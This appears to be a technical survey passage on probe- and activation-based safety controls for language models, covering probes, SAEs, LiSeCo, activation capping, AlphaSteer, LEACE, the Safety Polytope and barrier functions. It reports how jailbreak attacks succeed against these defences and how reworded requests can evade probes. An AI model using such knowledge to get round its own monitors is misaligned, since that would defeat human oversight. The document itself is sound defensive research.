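Testing on held-out topics exposes many accidental correlates. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), for example, trains safety probes on six benchmarks and tests them on a seventh. A feature studied by Kantamneni and colleagues detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. Linear probes can fail too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested methods for detecting whether a question was answerable. On data similar to the training set, linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best SAE features about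 0.8, but both did much worse on one of the datasets from outside the training distribution.

The test data must also make shortcuts useless. Wu and Wei found that in many publicly available safety datasets, a text's words alone reveal its label, so they built pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label. One text asks which printer produces passable twenty pound notes at home, and the other asks the same about stage money, so a probe that responds only to "printer" gives both the same score.

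The next test is a causal intervention. Researchers change the hidden state along the signal's direction, or remove its component in that direction, and check whether the output changes as the concept would predict. They also need to test random changes of similar size, since any large enough change will disturb a model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truth probe into SAE features, then separately removes features that matter to both the probe and the model's behaviour, features aligned only with the probe, and random features. The features most aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used.

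Other experiments also show that how well a signal can be read may not predict its causal effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a truth label perfectly, yet adding small amounts of the corresponding direction had no effect in two of the test conditions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, the probe's confidence on a question had no correlation with the effect of steering on that question ($r = -0.002$). *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models through training and found that directions become readable long before they have any causal effect.

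Designers can trade a little accuracy for a signal they can act on. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts linear probes to directions where a change strongly affects later layers. This lowered median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but substantially improved steering, particularly in early and middle layers.

### Axioms for a whole interpretation

A circuit-level variable comes with a larger claim, which covers how the network computes the variable and how the network then uses it. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four axioms for testing such claims. They divide the network into a sequence of components and pair each one with a step of a human-readable program. Let $h_i$ be the network's state after component $i$, let $g_i$ be step $i$ of the program, and let $p_i$ be the program's value after that step. An abstraction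 function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's state into the program's symbols, much as a probe does. A concretization function $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into a network state.

For a chosen $\epsilon$, each axiom must hold at every $i$ with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ over random inputs:

1. Prefix equivalence: $\alpha_i(h_i) = p_i$. The network and the program agree after their first $i$ stages.
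2. Component equivalence: $\alpha_i(h_i) = g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(h_{i-1}))$. Step $i$ does the same as component $i$ when it starts from the network's own state.
3. Prefix replaceability: giving $\gamma_i(p_i)$ to the rest of the network leaves the output unchanged.
4. Component replaceability: replacing component $i$ alone with step $i$, with a translation on each side, leaves the output unchanged.

The equivalence axioms test whether the program describes the hidden states correctly, while the replaceability axioms are tested by causal intervention. Testing components one at a time is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 50 components differed from its step in the program on 2% of inputs, then in the worst case the program would be wrong at some step on every input.

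Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the two-block network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. According to the interpretation, the first block parses the text into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block then check the formula against different assignments. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

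To check the axioms, they counted failures on test formulas and calculated 95% upper confidence bounds on $\epsilon$. The first block's states matched the parsed clauses on every test formula when the order of the two terms in a clause was ignored, so the bound is about 0.00004. Replacing the block with the parser changed the output on at most 4.2% of formulas.

They compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one lists, for each neuron, assignments that are each enough to activate it. The other uses decision trees, which can express any logical combination of assignments. The simpler description got the neurons' states wrong on up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the trees. Yet replacing the neurons with the simpler description changed at most 0.29% of the outputs, compared with 1.28% for the trees. An analyst who looked only at outputs would have chosen the less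 accurate description of the hidden states, which is the wrong choice if a constraint will apply to those states.

The substitution also worked well only with active neurons set to 2, although the abstraction function counts any neuron above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, the trees changed up to 24.9% of outputs. A state can thus have the right label under the signal without affecting later layers as the label suggests.

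### Stability under paraphrase

If a user rewords a request without changing its meaning, a signal for that meaning should stay roughly the same. Ladner and Althoff tested this for SAEs and for transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They used three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. A medium paraphrase replaces every content word before a chosen target word. In a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

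For each sentence, they recorded the target word's hidden states under the paraphrases and drew the tightest box around them. They then searched the box for the state that most changed which 20 features were strongest. The table gives the overlap between that state's top 20 features and the original 20, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The first three columns of figures are for the worst layer, and the last three are averages over all layers.

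| Model and network | Minor, worst | Medium, worst | Major, worst | Minor, average | Medium, average | Major, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
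| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.27 means the two sets share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means they share about two. Other states in the box could be even worse, but the box also contains states that no paraphrase produced. One example sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and a minor paraphrase might change "someone" to "somebody". The search found a point in the box where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight, but that point may not correspond to any real sentence.

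Stable features are not enough, since an SAE that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap while revealing nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure faithfulness. They call an SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}_k$ of hidden states at layer $k$ if

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

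An error bound of $\delta$ means that no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the set. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the feed-forward layer's. An adversarial search gives a lower bound on the smallest valid $\delta$, and a verifier that encloses every possible error in the set gives an upper bound.

For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the certified upper bound was typically below 1. Adversarial inputs changed the residual stream by similar amounts, so the error is not small by comparison. The gap grew in later layers for all model families. In GPT-2 the lower bound rose along with the upper one, so a loose upper bound cannot fully explain the growth. For Llama 3.2 1B's SAE at layer 1, the median smallest $\delta$ ranged from 0.055 to 0.225 for minor paraphrases and from 0.187 to 1.935 for major ones.

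Verification-aware training reduces these errors. Ordinary SAE training penalises reconstruction errors on recorded states. This method also penalises the size of the whole set of errors that states in the box could produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, it cut the certified bound by about 90%. The average number of active features on ordinary inputs fell from 74.4 to 13.9, and reconstruction became somewhat less accurate. The benefit depended on the size of the box. When every box extended 0.1 in each direction from the original state, retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95, but when the boxes extended only 0.01, it raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

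The features themselves remained unstable after retraining. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature provably stays there if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest possible activation in the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful SAE should show different features. This explanation is plausible, but the 21% doesn't establish how much of the instability comes from the model, because hidden states can change without changing the top prediction. More features may also stay in the top 20 than the verifier can prove.

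The certificates also don't cover every paraphrase of a sentence. Verifiers cannot yet propagate a useful set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each box from the states they recorded at that layer. A paraphrase they didn't run could produce a state outside the box. Connecting the layers would require each box to contain everything the previous layer can output. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small for this.

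A linear probe can read the model's own states directly, so designers don't have to check whether a substitute network is faithful to the model. Over a box of states with centre $m$ and half-widths $r_j$, the raw score of a probe with weights $w$ stays within $\sum_j |w_j|\,r_j$ of $w \cdot m$, so designers can calculate exactly how far it can move within the box. They still need the other tests to learn whether the score measures what they think it does.

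### Missed violations and needless corrections

A constraint built on a bad signal can miss a violation, as the pharmacy's first probe did. If the allowed region requires features that represent growing pathogens to be inactive, a reworded request that leaves them inactive gets through. A violation can also get through after the signal has detected it, if later layers don't use the direction that the correction changes. The correction then lowers the score to its limit without changing the text.

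A signal can also trigger needless corrections, and these can easily outnumber the justified ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the signal flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones.

Such corrections can make good answers worse. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's hidden states differed between complying with a user and agreeing with a correct statement, but that adding a single vector computed from both could not target one without the other. A correction meant to reduce flattery could therefore also make the model less likely to agree with users who are right. In the medical experiments in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, about 88% of the signal for one kind of error overlapped with computation the model needed for the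 task, and erasing that signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

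## Moving a hidden state into an allowed region

Once designers have chosen a signal and a limit, they need a rule for changing hidden states whose signal exceeds the limit. If the signal is linear in the hidden state, a short calculation gives the smallest change that brings the signal back within the limit.

### The smallest correction

Let the signal be $w \cdot h$ and the limit $c$. The allowed region $w \cdot h \le c$ is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. We want the shortest vector $\delta$ for which $w \cdot (h + \delta) \le c$.

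Any $\delta$ is the sum of a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to $w$. The second part adds length without changing the score, so the best $\delta$ has none of it and equals $-t\,w$ for some number $t$. Subtracting $t\,w$ lowers the score by $t\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the score has to fall by $w \cdot h - c$. The edited state is therefore

$$E(h) = h - \frac{\max(0,\; w \cdot h - c)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

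If $w = (3, 4)$, $c = 5$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the score is $3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 1 = 10$, which is 5 above the limit $c$. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 25$, we subtract $\tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (0.6,\, 0.8)$ from $h$ and get $(1.4,\, 0.2)$. The new score is $4.2 + 0.8 = 5$, which is at the limit. This correction has length 1. Lowering only the second number in $h$ would also reach the limit, but would take a change of 1.25.

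"Smallest" here means the shortest distance in the space of hidden states. The formula ignores how strongly later layers depend on the direction $w$, so a short correction can disturb the model more than a longer one along another direction. The edited state lies on the boundary, so rounding can leave it slightly outside the allowed region. Designers can allow for this by setting a slightly stricter limit than they need.

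### LiSeCo's permitted range

LiSeCo applies this correction at many layers, with a separate probe for each. The probe at layer $\ell$ computes $\sigma(w_\ell \cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the user permits scores from $\alpha_{\min}$ to $\alpha_{\max}$. The sigmoid always increases, so a limit on the probability is also a limit on the raw score $w_\ell \cdot h$. Its inverse, $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, converts one into the other. A maximum probability of 0.005, for example, becomes a maximum raw score of about −5.29. The correction is

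$$\theta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma^{-1}(\alpha_{\max}) - w_\ell \cdot h}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2}\, w_\ell & \text{if the score is above } \alpha_{\max} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^{-1}(\alpha_{\min}) - w_\ell \cdot h}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2}\, w_\ell & \text{if the score is below } \alpha_{\min} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof in the paper's appendix prints the function where it should print the inverse. Code that copied the misprint would use a target raw score of 0.50 (a probability of about 62%) instead of −5.29.

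Ideally, the method would choose the corrections for all layers together and minimise their total size, since each correction changes the next layer's input. That problem has no closed-form solution, and solving it numerically would slow down generation. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore minimise the correction at each layer separately. The scores still end up in the permitted range, though the total correction may be larger than necessary.

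They also derive, but don't test, a version that fixes the length of the change and lowers the score as far as that length allows. The solution is a step of that length along the probe's direction, much like ordinary steering. This limits how much the hidden state changes but no longer guarantees that the score is in range.

### Toxicity, sentiment and Spanish

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained the toxicity probes to predict an existing classifier's scores for 30,000 online comments. They trained the sentiment probes on 30,000 reviews and tweets, and the language probes on about 2,000 sentences in English and Spanish. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. On Llama, 250 labelled comments were enough to train a decent toxicity probe.

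The models then continued ten-word prompts, with 160 to 186 prompts per model for toxicity and 500 for sentiment. The unmodified model had continued half of these prompts in a toxic or negative way. With the range set to 0–0.005, LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as Linear AcT, which learns a map from the hidden states of undesirable text to those of desirable text. LiSeCo did better than ActAdd and prompting, and a separate language model rated its text as more natural. It also left continuations that were already harmless largely unchanged, whereas the other methods often made them less fluent.

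The same toxicity and sentiment classifiers labelled the training data and scored the results. If a classifier misses some kind of toxic text, the probes learn to miss it too, and the evaluation does not count it as toxic.

The language experiment steered the model to continue English prompts in Spanish. The table shows the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the continuation was Spanish. The last three rows use texts unlike those in the probes' training data.

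| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

On unfamiliar texts, Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese. Its probes had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so a state that led to French could plausibly satisfy a limit on "English". The constraint would then hold at every layer even though the text was in the wrong language. Gemma also tended to start in English and switch after several tokens, sometimes mid-sentence. More generally, LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property.

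The choice of layers mattered a lot. Correcting only the middle layer of Llama gave a Spanish probability of 0.783, while correcting every layer from 8 onwards gave 0.987. Correcting the first eight layers too didn't improve this figure, but it raised the text's perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts it) from 11.0 to 21.5. For Mistral, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 41.8.

### When the guarantee would reach the text

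Appendix C of the LiSeCo paper gives a sufficient condition for control of hidden states to carry over to the text. Let $f_\ell(h)$ be the probe's score after layer $\ell$, let $G_\ell(h)$ be the output that the remaining layers produce from $h$, and let $a$ be the function that scores the output for toxicity. The condition is

$$f_\ell(h) = a(G_\ell(h)) \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

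If the condition holds, the probe's score equals the text's score, so keeping the first in the permitted range also keeps the second there. But the probe's score is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, while the text's score involves dozens of nonlinear layers and a second neural network. The condition also treats the output as a function of one vector, whereas a real continuation depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens and on random draws.

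For a useful bound, it is enough that the probe's score and the text's score differ by at most some $\epsilon$ on the states that the method passes to the next layer. The text's score is then at most $\alpha_{\max} + \epsilon$. The probe's accuracy on ordinary text does not give this $\epsilon$, because it is measured on states that the model produced naturally, and the correction creates new ones. Estimating $\epsilon$ would require running the rest of the model from corrected states and comparing the probe's score with the score of the resulting text.

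### Capping a projection

Activation capping uses the same geometry without a toxicity probe. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues start from a direction $v$ that separates a model's default persona, the helpful Assistant, from other characters it can play. If $v$ has length 1, the rule is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - v \cdot h)\, v$$

The cap $\tau$ is a minimum, despite its name. If the state's projection onto the axis falls below $\tau$, the method raises the projection to $\tau$. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged.

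The user chooses LiSeCo's limit, which is a probability, whereas $\tau$ is based on the range of projections that the model normally produces. For each model, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 samples in which it answered questions as the Assistant or as another character. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections because this gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. The average projection for ordinary Assistant responses is close to $\tau$. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, the cap changes about half of them, mostly by a small amount.

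Capping had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once, and for Qwen3-32B the best range was layers 46 to 53. Capping guarantees that the state at each of these layers is at least as far towards the Assistant end of the axis as $\tau$. A model can meet this condition and still answer a harmful request in the Assistant's usual voice, so the method is better suited to attacks that work by changing the persona.

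The threshold also depends on the texts used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. To test a language, the study projects the model's average default state in that language onto the English axis and subtracts the English cap. If the result is negative, the model's normal state is already below the minimum, so the cap would alter ordinary answers.

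### Leaving benign states alone

LiSeCo and activation capping specify where a corrected state must end up. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead starts from the states that should not change. It adds $\Delta h$ to each hidden state, where $\Delta$ is a learned matrix with two properties:

$$\Delta h \approx 0 \ \text{ for benign prompts}, \qquad \Delta h \approx r \ \text{ for malicious prompts}$$

Here $r$ is a direction that makes the model refuse. To get the first property, the method restricts $\Delta$ to the null space of the benign states (the directions in which those states have no component). It then fits $\Delta$ to the malicious states by least squares.

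For example, suppose typical benign states have the form $(a, b, 0)$ and a typical malicious state is $(1, 2, 3)$. The rule $\Delta h = \tfrac{h_3}{3}\,r$ adds nothing to those benign states and exactly $r$ to the malicious one, however large $r$ is. But it also adds nothing to a disguised malicious request with the state $(1, 2, 0)$, and it adds $r/5$ to an unusual benign request with the state $(1, 2, 0.6)$. Real benign states usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the constraint can protect them only approximately.

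*AlphaSteer* reports that its method induced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports better trade-offs for its own method than for AlphaSteer on three models, with AlphaSteer degrading most on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its method sets the steering strength with one number per token, so users can see which tokens triggered the steering. Neither method guarantees that a malicious state will reach a specified region.

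### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to make a concept unreadable from the hidden states. The best-known exact method is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. Let $z$ be 1 if a text contains the concept and 0 otherwise. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and $g$ the covariance between the hidden state and $z$. For such a yes-or-no concept, $g$ points along the difference of means. The direction of the best linear probe under squared error is $\beta = \Sigma^{-1} g$, provided that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. The edit is

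$$h' = h - \frac{\beta \cdot (h - \mu)}{\beta \cdot g}\; g$$

After LEACE's edit, $\beta \cdot h' = \beta \cdot \mu$ for every state, so all states lie on one hyperplane. LiSeCo and LEACE both measure a state with the probe, but LiSeCo moves it along the probe's direction, while LEACE moves it along the difference of means.

This matters in the earlier example $h = (c + n,\, n)$, where $c$ marks the concept and $n$ is noise. The probe's direction is $(1, -1)$ and the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. If half the texts contain the concept and the noise averages zero, LEACE turns each state into $(n + 0.5,\, n)$, which contains no trace of $c$. Removing the component along the probe's direction would give $(n + c/2,\; n + c/2)$, from which another linear probe could still partly recover the concept.

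The guarantee holds because, after the edit, texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average hidden state. Any linear predictor therefore has the same average score on both groups. For a convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, the predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss at its average score. Always guessing that average score would therefore do at least as well as the predictor.

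A nonlinear predictor can still use other differences between the groups when their averages are equal. In the earlier example of two coordinates with the same sign, the averages are equal from the start, so LEACE changes nothing.

Even a linear score can reveal the concept when measured by accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in texts without the concept. In texts with the concept, it is −1 in 90% of them and 9 in the rest. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE again changes nothing. But if half the texts contain the concept, a classifier that predicts the concept whenever the coordinate is below −0.5 is right 95% of the time.

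The guarantee also applies to a distribution of texts as a whole, whereas LiSeCo's applies to each state. If someone estimates $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $g$ from a sample, the guarantee holds exactly for that sample but only approximately for new texts.

### The Safety Polytope

A single limit may be too simple for something as varied as harmful text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn several limits at once. Their method, the Safety Polytope (SaP), first passes the hidden state through a "concept encoder", a linear layer followed by a function that sets negative values to zero. This produces a vector $f(h)$ with 16,384 entries. The allowed region is

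$$C = \{\,h : \phi_k \cdot f(h) \le \xi_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K\,\}$$

Training learns the encoder, the directions $\phi_k$ and the limits $\xi_k$. Each of the $K$ conditions defines one flat side, or facet, of the region in the encoder's space. The training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{safe } i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\kappa + \phi_k \cdot f_i - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe } i} \big[\kappa - \phi_{z(i)} \cdot f_i + \xi_{z(i)}\big]_+ \;+\; \text{penalties}$$

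where $f_i$ is the encoded state of example $i$ and $[x]_+$ means $\max(0, x)$. A safe example adds to the loss unless it satisfies every limit by a margin of $\kappa$. An unsafe example has to break only one, the facet $z(i)$ that the training procedure assigns to it. This is usually the facet it violates most, but the procedure reassigns some examples at random so that they don't all use the same few facets. The penalties favour small weights and encoded vectors with few active entries.

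In the attack experiments, Chen and colleagues used coarse labels, marking every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including words such as "the". They did not give the method any categories of harm, yet some facets specialised. In a dataset about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to bullying and another mainly to sexual content.

### What an approximate solver guarantees

When there are several limits, correcting a state to meet one can make it violate another. For example, with the limits $h_1 \le 1$ and $h_2 \le h_1$, correcting $(3, 3)$ to meet the first gives $(1, 3)$, which violates the second. Correcting that to meet the second gives $(2, 2)$, which violates the first again. If we keep alternating, the state approaches $(1, 1)$, the allowed point nearest to the start, and the remaining violation halves each round without reaching zero. When the limits are linear, standard solvers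 can find the nearest point directly. SaP's encoder is nonlinear, so the nearest point in its region can't be found this simply.

On paper, SaP looks for the allowed state closest to the original, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. In practice, Chen and colleagues take 100 gradient steps to reduce

$$\lVert h - h_0\rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_k [v_k(h)]_+ + \lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_k \min(0,\, v_k(h)), \qquad v_k(h) = \phi_k \cdot f(h) - \xi_k$$

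where $h_0$ is the original state and $v_k$ is the amount by which $h$ exceeds limit $k$. The exact problem would guarantee that the new state is allowed, that the change is as small as possible, and that allowed states stay as they are. The approximation guarantees none of these.

The objective now penalises violations instead of forbidding them. For Ministral 8B, $\lambda_{\text{unsafe}}$ was 0.25, so changing a coordinate improves the objective only if the total violation falls by more than 4 for each unit of change. Where it falls more slowly, the best solution leaves the violation in place. The last term rewards movement deeper into the region, so it can also move a state that was already inside, unless the program checks for this first. For Qwen2 1.5B, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ was 5,000 and $\lambda_{\text{unsafe}}$ only 10. The optimiser could then let the state violate one limit to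 move it a little further inside another. Even with better weights, the state may not reach the region within 100 steps.

Developers could restore part of the guarantee with little extra computation by checking the limits again after the last step and stopping the answer if the state still violates one. Every state passed to the next layer would then be in the region, but some answers would be left unfinished.

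### SaP's accuracy and attack results

SaP performed well in experiments despite the missing guarantee. Chen and colleagues compared it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small neural network with about the same number of parameters. They trained the MLP to separate safe from unsafe states, then used it for the same kind of correction. They tested nine attacks and reserved one, Adaptive Attack, for evaluation. Of the other eight, SaP's training data covered only the three that worked best against each model. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns give the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the nine attacks.

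| Model | Accuracy, SaP | Accuracy, MLP | ASR, no defence | ASR, SaP | ASR, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2 | 97.3 | 12.9 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 90.8 | 92.9 | 55.8 | 3.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 84.0 | 87.6 | 27.6 | 11.8 | 16.4 |

The MLP classified better than SaP on all three models but worked much worse for correcting hidden states. Against the AutoPrompt attack on Ministral, correcting with the MLP raised the attack's success rate from 48% to 74%. Chen and colleagues attribute SaP's advantage in correction to its geometry. They may be right, but the two methods also used different training losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry.

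SaP's effect on Qwen2 varied widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. Adaptive Attack succeeded every time with or without SaP, while the average success rate of the other eight attacks fell from 18.5% to 0.8%. SaP did reduce Adaptive Attack's success rate on other models, from 100% to 14% on Ministral and from 60% to 2% on Llama 2.

SaP hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the system instead replaced each flagged token with "Sorry", Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The polytope must have flagged many harmless tokens, and correcting them lowered the score far less than refusing did. But under many attacks the corrected Ministral model produced incoherent text, so some of the reduction in its attack success rate may not come from refusals.

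The encoder reduced the average success rate over seven attacks from 51.5% to 1.7% for Ministral, but made little difference for Qwen2. Adding facets helped up to about 20 or 30, and many of them stayed inactive during training.

### How many facets, and what shape?

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) replaces SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder and trains a separate classifier for each of 14 categories of harm. The method groups the unsafe examples into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as the starting direction for one plane. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, two planes were enough in 12 of the 13 categories run, with accuracies between about 95% and 99%. On the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, using two planes sometimes reduced accuracy. For child abuse, accuracy was 83% with two planes, compared with 93% for five planes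 that started in random directions.

Uehara and colleagues see this as evidence that each category's boundary is close to linear in the autoencoder's features. The saving over SaP is smaller than it first appears, because SaP's 20 to 30 facets covered all kinds of harm together, and Uehara and colleagues used 36 constraints when they trained one model for all 14 categories. They chose the number of planes by how cleanly the unsafe examples formed clusters, so the result does not show that two planes give the highest accuracy.

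Uehara and colleagues then tried cones, which suit unsafe states that spread out from a common point. A state $z$ in the autoencoder's features is unsafe if the angle between $z - a$ and the cone's axis is smaller than $\alpha$, where $a$ is the cone's tip. At $\alpha = 90°$ the cone becomes a half-space. In the combined model, cones reached an accuracy of 95.6% and flat planes 94.0%. They attribute the flat model's lower accuracy to the fact that it doesn't rescale its directions to equal length, as the cone model does. Cylinders did worse than flat planes on Qwen2. They did slightly better in the combined model, but 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero, so their shape contributed little.

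None of these experiments corrected a hidden state or tested an attack designed to evade the classifier. In a blocking test with 482 prompts, the flat version on Qwen2 blocked 84.1% of harmful prompts, up from 82.4%, but allowed 89.3% of helpful prompts, down from 96.5%.

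## Keeping a whole generation inside the region with barrier functions

The corrections described so far adjust each hidden state separately. Generating an answer produces a sequence of hidden states at every layer, and designers may want to keep the whole sequence in the allowed region. Control engineers have the same problem with cars and robots, and one of their standard tools is the control barrier function.

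### The barrier condition

A controlled system has a state $x$, such as a car's position, and a control $u$ that someone can choose. The state changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $f$ is the motion without any control and $g$ describes how the control affects it. The allowed region is $C = \{x : b(x) \ge 0\}$, so $b$ is zero on the edge and negative outside. At every moment, the controller has to choose a $u$ for which

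$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. This limits how fast $b$ can fall, and the limit becomes stricter near the edge. Suppose $b$ is a car's distance from a wall in metres and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. At 10 metres, the car may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second. At 2 metres it may approach at only 1 metre per second, and at the wall it has to stop.

To see why this keeps the state inside, consider the quantity $e^{\alpha t}\,b$. Its rate of change is $e^{\alpha t}(\dot{b} + \alpha b)$, which the condition makes non-negative. The quantity therefore never falls below its starting value, which gives

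$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

If $b(0)$ is at least zero, $b$ never becomes negative. If the state starts outside the region, the violation shrinks at least exponentially, but it may never reach zero.

The function $b$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one control meets the condition. For a car without brakes, the distance to the wall is not a control barrier function. Engineers usually replace the control the system would have used with the nearest one that meets the condition. With a single barrier, the permitted controls form a half-space, so the nearest one is given by the projection from the previous section, applied to the control instead of the state. With several barriers, finding the nearest one requires solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints.

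### Text scores and the first token

To use a barrier function on a language model, researchers have to decide what counts as the state, the control and the passage of time. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) treat the text so far as the state, each new token as a time step, and the filter's intervention in the choice of the next token as the control. They built the system from Llama 3 and RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and found that it reduced the number of interventions needed. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) also applies the filter to the predicted token. Because the barrier scores text, this approach doesn't require showing that a hidden state predicts the text. The classifier still has to be right about what is harmful, and running it during generation takes time.

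CBF-LLM acts after the model has computed its next-token probabilities. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, act inside the network instead. They treat depth as continuous time, so that attention and the feed-forward parts give each token's vector a velocity. They change the architecture so that a controller can move the first token's vector freely as it passes through the network. The first token then acts like a prefix added to the prompt to discourage toxic text, except that the controller can change its vector during the computation. The barrier is $b = \gamma - s(y)$, where $y$ is the last token's vector, $s$ is a toxicity score for the text with the predicted token added, and $\gamma$ is the highest score allowed.

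The controller moves the first token, but $b$ depends on the last one, which the first can influence only through attention. The control therefore doesn't appear in $\dot{b}$, only in the next derivative. A driver has the same difficulty, because the pedals set the car's acceleration and not its speed. The solution is to apply the barrier argument twice. Define

$$\psi = \dot{b} + \alpha b$$

and require $\dot{\psi} \ge -\alpha_1 \psi$. If $\psi$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, which means that $\dot{b} \ge -\alpha b$ throughout. If $b$ also starts non-negative, it stays non-negative too.

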